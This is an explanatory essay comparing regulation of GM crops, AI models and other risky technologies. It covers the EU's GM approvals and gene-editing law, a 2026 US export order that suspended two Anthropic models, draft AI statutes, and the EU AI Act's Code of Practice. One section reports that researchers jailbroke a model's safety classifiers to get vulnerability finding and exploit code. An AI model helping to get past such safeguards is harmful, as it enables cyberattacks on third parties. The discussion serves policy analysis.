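The deadlock began before the current laws. In 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. GM soy from America started arriving in European ports the same year. The EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. No law established this moratorium, and the EU denied that it existed.

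The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and the EU passed its new rules while the case was pending. The first crop approved after the moratorium was Bt11 sweet corn. The committee split six to six on it, with three abstentions, according to Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation*. The Commission approved it in May 2004.

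The WTO panel issued its report in September 2006. It applied a treaty that requires countries to base their food safety measures on a risk assessment and to process applications without "undue delay". The panel found that the moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications that the complaint covered, and ruled against nine national bans in six countries. The treaty allows provisional bans when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops and found no reason for a ban.

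The panel declined to rule on whether GM crops are safe, whether they are "like" ordinary crops under trade law, and whether the EU may require approval before sale. It also left open whether the precautionary principle (roughly, that a government may act against a serious danger before it is proven) had become a general rule of international law. The decision therefore mostly concerned delay and missing paperwork, although supporters on both sides often describe it as a verdict on the technology.

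The EU did not appeal, so the ruling became final, but it changed very little about what farmers grew. World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* notes that EFSA kept finding no scientific justification for the national bans, yet the Commission allowed them to continue. The Commission had tried to end some of the bans, but in 2009, 22 of 27 governments voted to let Austria and Hungary keep theirs, even though governments could not agree on whether to approve any single crop.

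### What counts as an objection

Five scholars sent the WTO panel a brief that neither side had asked for. The panel accepted it but found no need to take it into account. The scholars, David Winickoff, Sheila Jasanoff, Lawrence Busch, Robin Grove-White and Brian Wynne (the sociologist who objected at Windscale), developed the brief's argument in *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (2005).

Before measuring anything, an assessor has to choose which harms to count, how many years to look ahead, whether to assume that farmers follow instructions, and what to compare the GM crop with. A weedkiller-tolerant crop may look harmless next to a field that the farmer already sprays heavily, and damaging next to an organic one. Two assessors who choose differently can accept all the same data and still disagree about the result. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff showed that countries also make these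 choices differently. American regulators mostly asked whether the final product was dangerous, British ones looked at the process of genetic modification, and Germans debated the state's whole program of supporting the technology.

The choice of questions determines which objections a government can make. Suppose a government worries that patented seed will leave small farmers dependent on a few companies. The 2003 Regulation let the Commission consider "other legitimate factors", but the Commission admitted that it had never been able to justify an EU-wide refusal on those grounds when EFSA considered a product safe. So, like the objectors at Windscale, the government had to recast its worry as a claim about danger, in this case to health or the environment. EFSA would reject the claim, and nobody would have addressed the worry about dependence. Winickoff and his coauthors wanted trade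 law to give countries more discretion where knowledge is limited and values conflict, especially countries that had consulted their public properly.

The European Commission agreed with part of this diagnosis, writing that governments' objections were "most often not based on scientific considerations". Focus groups with ordinary people also support it. Claire Marris, Wynne and colleagues held 55 of them in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked why anyone needed the crops, who would profit, and who would answer for mistakes, but they did not demand zero risk. Wynne already held the theory that these findings support, so the same findings from other researchers would be stronger evidence.

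### The case that politics overrode sound science

A simpler reading is that scientists answered the safety question and politicians ignored them. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded projects, covering 25 years and over 500 research groups, and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were more dangerous to health than conventional foods.

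New evidence has also dealt with specific scares. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumors in rats fed GM maize for two years. The team used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumors anyway, and the journal retracted the paper. The EU then paid for a larger two-year feeding study, which found no harm from the same maize.

On this view, it was reasonable to limit governments to arguments about risk. If any national value can justify a ban, a government can shut out a foreign competitor and call the reason cultural. The framing argument also overstates how sophisticated many of the opponents were. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey that the Commission cites, Europeans described GM food as likely to be unsafe or even harmful, which is a belief about risk that the evidence has gone against.

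The evidence of safety is strong for the crops that people have tested and eaten for decades. It is weaker evidence that the governments were wrong to vote no, because a feeding study cannot show whether farmers should depend on patented seed. Some environmental questions, such as what a crop will do to wild plants over 50 years, are close to what Weinberg called trans-scientific. The National Academies also reported that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a major problem where farmers relied too heavily on GM crops. That harm comes from how people farm, so assessing it requires the kind of assumption that Winickoff and his coauthors wanted assessors to discuss openly.

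### Britain asks the public

Britain had meanwhile held its own public debate, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. The government paid about £500,000 for it, and an independent board ran it. The organizers began with nine small workshops to find out which questions people wanted to discuss. Then, over six weeks, communities held about 675 open meetings, and some 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. As a check, the organizers recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue, who met in small groups, spent two weeks researching it themselves, and met again.

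More than half of the people who returned questionnaires opposed GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, and about 2% accepted them under all circumstances. Over 90% agreed that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did. The 77 recruits started out less hostile than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some possible benefits, particularly in medicine and for poor countries, but they also worried more about the risks. The board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage more with the subject.

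The people at the meetings had chosen to come, so they may not have represented the public. Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues evaluated the exercise independently in *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), and some of them helped survey a representative sample just after the exercise ended. A little over a third of that sample opposed GM food, around one in eight supported it, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. The evaluators concluded that "GM Nation?" had probably exaggerated outright opposition, but that unease and distrust of government and industry were widespread. A parliamentary committee blamed the short timetable and small budget for the failure to reach people who didn't already have strong views.

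The open meetings are therefore poor evidence of what Britons thought. The 77 recruits are better evidence because they did not volunteer out of conviction, but they were a small group and did their research while much of the press was hostile to GM food.

The debate also ended before the first results of the most relevant British experiment were published in October 2003. Scientists had planted GM and conventional versions of several crops side by side in about 60 fields per crop. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects, such as bees and butterflies, while GM maize fields had more. The differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop. The favourable result for GM maize was uncertain because farmers had treated most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to ban.

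In March 2004 the government opposed growing the beet and the rape but agreed to the maize, with conditions. The decisions followed the field results for each crop and satisfied few of the people who had filled in questionnaires. Within weeks Bayer, which had developed the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### Letting countries refuse

Directive 2015/412 gave governments a way to ban planting without disputing EFSA's findings. While an application is pending, a country can ask the company to exclude its territory from the application. The country need not give a reason, and the company has 30 days to respond, as The Conversation's *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe* explains. After approval, a country can impose its own ban, citing "compelling grounds" such as land use, socioeconomic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products.

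By the first deadline, in October 2015, 19 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude all or part of their territory, according to Down To Earth's *New directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue*. Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. None of the five countries that grew GM maize opted out, so the requests did not stop any existing cultivation, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). In Germany, at least, the companies did not object, according to *National prohibitions*, from the country's food safety agency, BVL.

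Two-thirds of the governments quickly opted out through a ban that required no claim about risk, which fits the framing argument. But this is a weak test of the argument, because most of them used the route that did not require them to give reasons.

Another hope was that countries with their own bans would stop blocking everyone else. Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands did vote to renew MON810 in 2017 after excluding it at home. But 11 of the 12 countries that voted against renewal had already opted out, so control over their own fields had not ended their opposition. They may have doubted that pollen and seed would stay within borders, thought the crop was bad for Europe as a whole, or found that a no vote was popular at home.

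In 2015, the Commission proposed the same kind of opt-out for GM food and feed. Parliament rejected it by a large majority, and its members' concerns included the supply of animal feed, as Parltrack records. So the old procedure still applies to imports. Parliament has also tried to stop imports. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* lists 36 resolutions against draft authorizations after December 2015, none of which bound the Commission.

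### Gene editing reopens the question

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way were still GM organisms under the 2001 Directive. Breeders and many scientists thought this absurd, because older techniques that mutate DNA at random with radiation or chemicals had long been exempt.

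Parliament adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which covers plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, and most of it will apply from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Plants in the first category, NGT-1, have only a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them much like ordinary crops. More heavily altered plants, called NGT-2, stay under the GM rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that countries can ban the planting of NGT-2 crops but not NGT-1 crops, and that NGT-1 seed bags need a label. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

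The law needed Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments. The governments had failed for two decades to agree on individual crops, but they agreed to exempt many future crops from the voting procedure.

The boundary between the two categories is partly biological and partly political. One criterion is a limit of 20 genetic changes. The French food safety agency, ANSES, criticized the scientific basis of the equivalence criteria in the Commission's original proposal, while EFSA defended them in 2024. A plant that tolerates weedkiller can never be NGT-1, even with just one small change, although conventional breeders have produced such plants too. Parliament asked for that exclusion, which looks like a judgment about how people should farm.

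Most opponents of GM crops have not changed their minds. Two months after the vote, Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) quoted Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology, who saw no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant without foreign DNA as a classic GM crop. Mute Schimpf of Friends of the Earth accused the EU of putting a few biotech giants' profits ahead of farmers' rights. The new law addresses her complaint slightly more than the old one did. Anyone seeking NGT-1 status must disclose the relevant patents that they know of, for a public database, and the Commission must monitor how patents affect breeders. But worrying findings about patents would not stop a plant from qualifying.

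In September 2026 a coalition of breeders, farmers and food companies challenged the law in the EU's courts, as GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports. They argue that NGT-1 plants are not equivalent to conventional ones, and that the law threatens GM-free businesses and lets patents concentrate the seed market. Gerd Winter, one of their lawyers, acknowledged that they may have trouble getting the case heard, because private parties face a high threshold for challenging EU legislation directly. If the court dismisses the case on that ground, it will not rule on whether the plants are equivalent.

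## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Nuclear reactors and GM crops go through approval procedures that legislatures wrote for them. The United States has no such procedure for AI models, but in June 2026 the government used export law to create something close to one. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

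### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had scrapped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders said it would slow American developers relative to China. Some officials had even talked of an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, according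 to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that commentators often describe. The order created no new licensing power, but another clause left every agency's existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

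Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

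Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model.

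The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models that night.

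On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

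### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American controls on civilian exports under a 2018 statute. It usually publishes rules that list which goods need a license for which countries, but it can also write privately to one company to say that a particular export now needs a license. Such a letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once with no public comment. BIS had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

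Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, even though nothing crossed a border. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents. A letter about exports could therefore bar an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco from using a model built in the same office.

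Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for this letter because the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not identify any military-intelligence use.

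The main legal dispute is over whether a company exports anything when it lets someone use a model. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. BIS itself said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

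The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might give the technology away bit by bit, because a rival could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can often work backwards from one to something like its source code. The second reply is that some answers might be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), suggests this could be so if they contain information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. That would justify a ban on those answers, but a ban on all access makes sense only if the safeguards fail to block them, which was the point in dispute.

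Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government dropped the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was previously his AI czar, gave the administration's side on June 13, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when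 he refused. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Officials were also worried about China and reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access, though Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass. One official said other companies' models had not been placed under controls because they were less capable than Mythos.

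On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find them without any bypass. It said outside testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that narrow jailbreaks affect every developer's models, so recalling models over them would, if done consistently, halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

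Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) reports that the company tried the exploit demonstration on at least eight other models, and that all of them could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If that is right, the reported bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement hadn't mentioned that Fable 5 had written exploit code.

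Better testing would not have settled all of this, because the two sides were measuring different things. Sacks judged the danger by what the model could do without its guardrails, and Anthropic by what had got through them. A regulator could reasonably care about either. Even a minor weakness in the guardrails may be worrying if the model behind them is very dangerous, particularly when nobody knows whether the weakness can be exploited further.

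### Outside criticism

Most outside commentators, including some who want the government to have this power, objected to how it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also argued that officials had wanted Fable 5 offline for Americans too, and used export law because it was available. Sacks's account supports this, since he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it altogether.

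The R Street Institute doubted that the controls could achieve their aim, because users can disguise their location and an American could pass the answers on to a foreigner. It also quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked the kind of questions that "normal defenders would ask AI". Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that companies might now tell the government less about their models.

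Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions on June 18 in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what tests supported the decision, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, partly answered them in July when he testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

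Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and CAISI could think the safeguards strong and still consider the remaining risk too high.

Many critics suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. In August a federal judge struck down the label as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling concerned a different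 department, so it is weak evidence about the motives for the June order. But Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons, so outsiders can't easily rule out retaliation.

### What the order decided

The order determined who could use the two models and when. It also reversed the burden of proof. Before June 12, Anthropic could sell a model unless the government found a legal ground to stop it. Afterwards, it needed permission from officials who had not told it what standard it had to meet.

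The effects went beyond Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the process in the June 2 order. That process is still formally voluntary, but a developer would be taking a risk by skipping it.

Nobody ruled on how serious the bypass had been. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording is consistent with either a grave problem that Anthropic had fixed or a minor one that officials had overestimated. Anthropic's concessions are also weak evidence, because it had good reason to settle whether or not it thought officials were right. It was preparing to sell shares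 to the public, and the risk that the government might switch off its products could have spoiled the sale, as Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The required level of safeguards also remains unknown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. How many harmless requests a company should refuse to stop one dangerous one is partly a value judgment, and Anthropic and the government worked it out in private.

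Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under its current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what the user could do with existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. The scale would have helped in June because the two sides could at least have argued about the same quantities. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a model comes off the market, which would be a risk acceptance criterion like the NRC's 0.1% limit.

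### Three proposals for a statute

Several proposals would replace this improvised power with one defined in law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, which Biometric Update describes in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

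| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If the government does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Developer may release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Training used more than 10^26 computing operations | Energy Department | Testing program opens within 90 days of enactment | A cooperating developer can probably release |
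| Anthropic's draft (power to block) | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Model stays available |

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is the closest to an ordinary license, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the bill had been law in June, the NSA would have examined Fable 5 before the launch. The agency might well have missed the bypass, since the government had already taken part in the testing and nobody found it then. As MeriTalk describes the bill, a flaw found three days after launch would not trigger a new review unless the developer substantially changed the model.

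Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing. But its ban on release applies to developers who don't cooperate, not to models that do badly in the tests. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licenses, so the bill postpones the decision about which test results are bad enough to block a release.

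Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed a foreseeable risk of disaster from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Sacks's account of a usable cyberweapon might have met that standard if he could prove it, but a handful of minor software flaws would not have. Both sides would have had to present their evidence to someone independent, which did not happen in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high standard for shutting down its products, and its draft would also prevent every other federal agency from suspending a model and override some state laws. The later section on audit laws covers the FRONTIER Act, which would give the emergency power to an official instead of a judge.

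The last column of the table may matter most in practice, and American drug law has tried both answers. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors in Europe then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale. The American AI Security Act resembles the 1938 version. Its deadline protects developers from delays like the one Pioneer faced with its maize in Europe, but if the NSA is short of staff, a model could reach the market before the agency has finished checking it.

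### Whether AI can be approved like a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum set of experiments and bases permission to sell at least partly on the results. In drug regulation, this keeps bad products off the market and gives companies that expect a strict review a reason to run trials they would otherwise skip and to abandon weak drugs early. It also gives doctors a reason to trust the drugs that are approved.

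Carpenter and Ezell thought that a simple copy of this system would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a specific molecule given at a set dose for a specific illness, but it is hard to say what the product is when a developer can keep changing a model and its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with two sets of safeguards, and it is debatable whether Fable 5 was still the product that Lutnick had restricted once it had the new classifier. Researchers running a drug trial can mostly name the harms in advance and count them, but experts cannot list all the possible harms from AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. Most side effects of a drug fall on the patient, while a hacker with an AI model harms other people. A drug also has one sponsor who answers for it, but many firms can have a hand in an AI product. In June, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, the host of its models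 and the source of the complaint.

They suggested that regulators learn from lighter rules and researchers improve the tests first, not that governments give up on approval. This is sensible advice if there is time to follow it. But Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a reactive response to misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) may come too late. They propose borrowing from several regulators, such as staged reviews during development from the FDA and built-in accident prevention from the NRC.

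Mark and Scher concede two obstacles. Courts are reluctant to let an agency claim a power of great economic importance unless Congress has clearly granted it, so approval of AI models would need a new statute. Agencies also write rules slowly, perhaps too slowly for AI. Reactor licensing began under similar uncertainty about harm, so that uncertainty may be less of a barrier than it looks. The lack of a stable product is a more serious problem. A reactor stays much the same after it is licensed, whereas Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of launch.

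### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology easily, but it doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, watching for mistakes, and limiting the damage mistakes can do.

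A developer can quickly turn off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in one evening. But doing so was already becoming more disruptive. After three days, hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, according to Anthropic, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, as infrastructure that a foreign supplier can cut off. If hospitals come to rely on a model as they do on electricity, a government will hesitate much longer before switching it off, even with better evidence of danger.

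One reply to Collingridge is that governments can start with strict rules and relax them later. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled several risky technologies, including genetic engineering in laboratories. Scientists and officials imposed tight containment rules in the 1970s, when nobody knew whether altered microbes would be dangerous, and loosened them as they gained experience. This approach works best when the early rules allow enough activity for people to learn from it. The release of Mythos 5 to selected institutions was a step of this kind, although the government did not publish what it had learned that justified loosening the restrictions further.

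Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), put more weight on accountability. They argue that being able to change course isn't enough, and that the people who steer a technology should also have to answer for how they do it. In June the government easily reversed its decision, but the public could not see why it had made the decision or why it reversed it.

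None of this flexibility exists for a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, so a later order to the developer would not remove those copies. A government has to decide about such models before their release, when it knows least about them.

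## The EU AI Act and who decides how much risk is acceptable

When Howard Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he did not tell the company how safe they had to be. The European Union's AI Act requires each developer to write its own safety standard, explain it to the regulator and apply it. Developers do not need a license to launch a model, and national governments do not vote on models as they do on GM crops. The European Commission supervises developers through its AI Office and can intervene after launch.

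### What the Act requires

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU, for example by endangering public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

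Article 55 requires these developers to test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after the developer has mitigated it.

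### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details of the Act. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. The chairs and vice-chairs of its safety and security chapter say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting of that chapter.

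*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

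A signatory about to release a new model first lists the risks the model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

It then analyzes each risk by collecting outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, testing the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

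Next, the developer compares the results with the risk acceptance criteria it must already have set out in its safety framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria are tiers of capability. One tier might be the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have understated the model's abilities or users may get around the safeguards.

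If the developer finds the risks acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It is due by the day the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

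### What the Code leaves to the developer

The Code's clauses on acceptance do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and they define their own "systemic risk tiers". They may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", and they make that determination. Their framework must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, but a developer can answer that they do not.

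CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose how much risk to accept, but stresses that they have to choose in advance, so they can't relax their standards just before a launch. This does constrain developers, but less than it seems to, because they can revise their frameworks at any time if they record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company could therefore loosen a criterion a month before a launch without anyone's consent, as long as it explained the change.

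### One test result, two answers

The choice of criterion can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose a developer asks people without laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a dangerous virus. 10% succeed with only a search engine, 38% with the best model already on the market, and 40% with the new model.

| Criterion | Limit | Result | Outcome |
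|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk: extra successes compared with the best existing model | 5 percentage points | 2 points | Pass |
| Absolute level: successes with the new model | 20% | 40% | Fail |

The argument for the added-risk criterion is that holding back the new model would prevent very little misuse, since people could use the older one instead. But each release raises the baseline for the next. If six more models each add four percentage points, all of them pass, and the success rate climbs from 40% to 64%. An absolute limit prevents this, but it may force a careful company to shelve a nearly harmless improvement while a competitor's model stays on sale.

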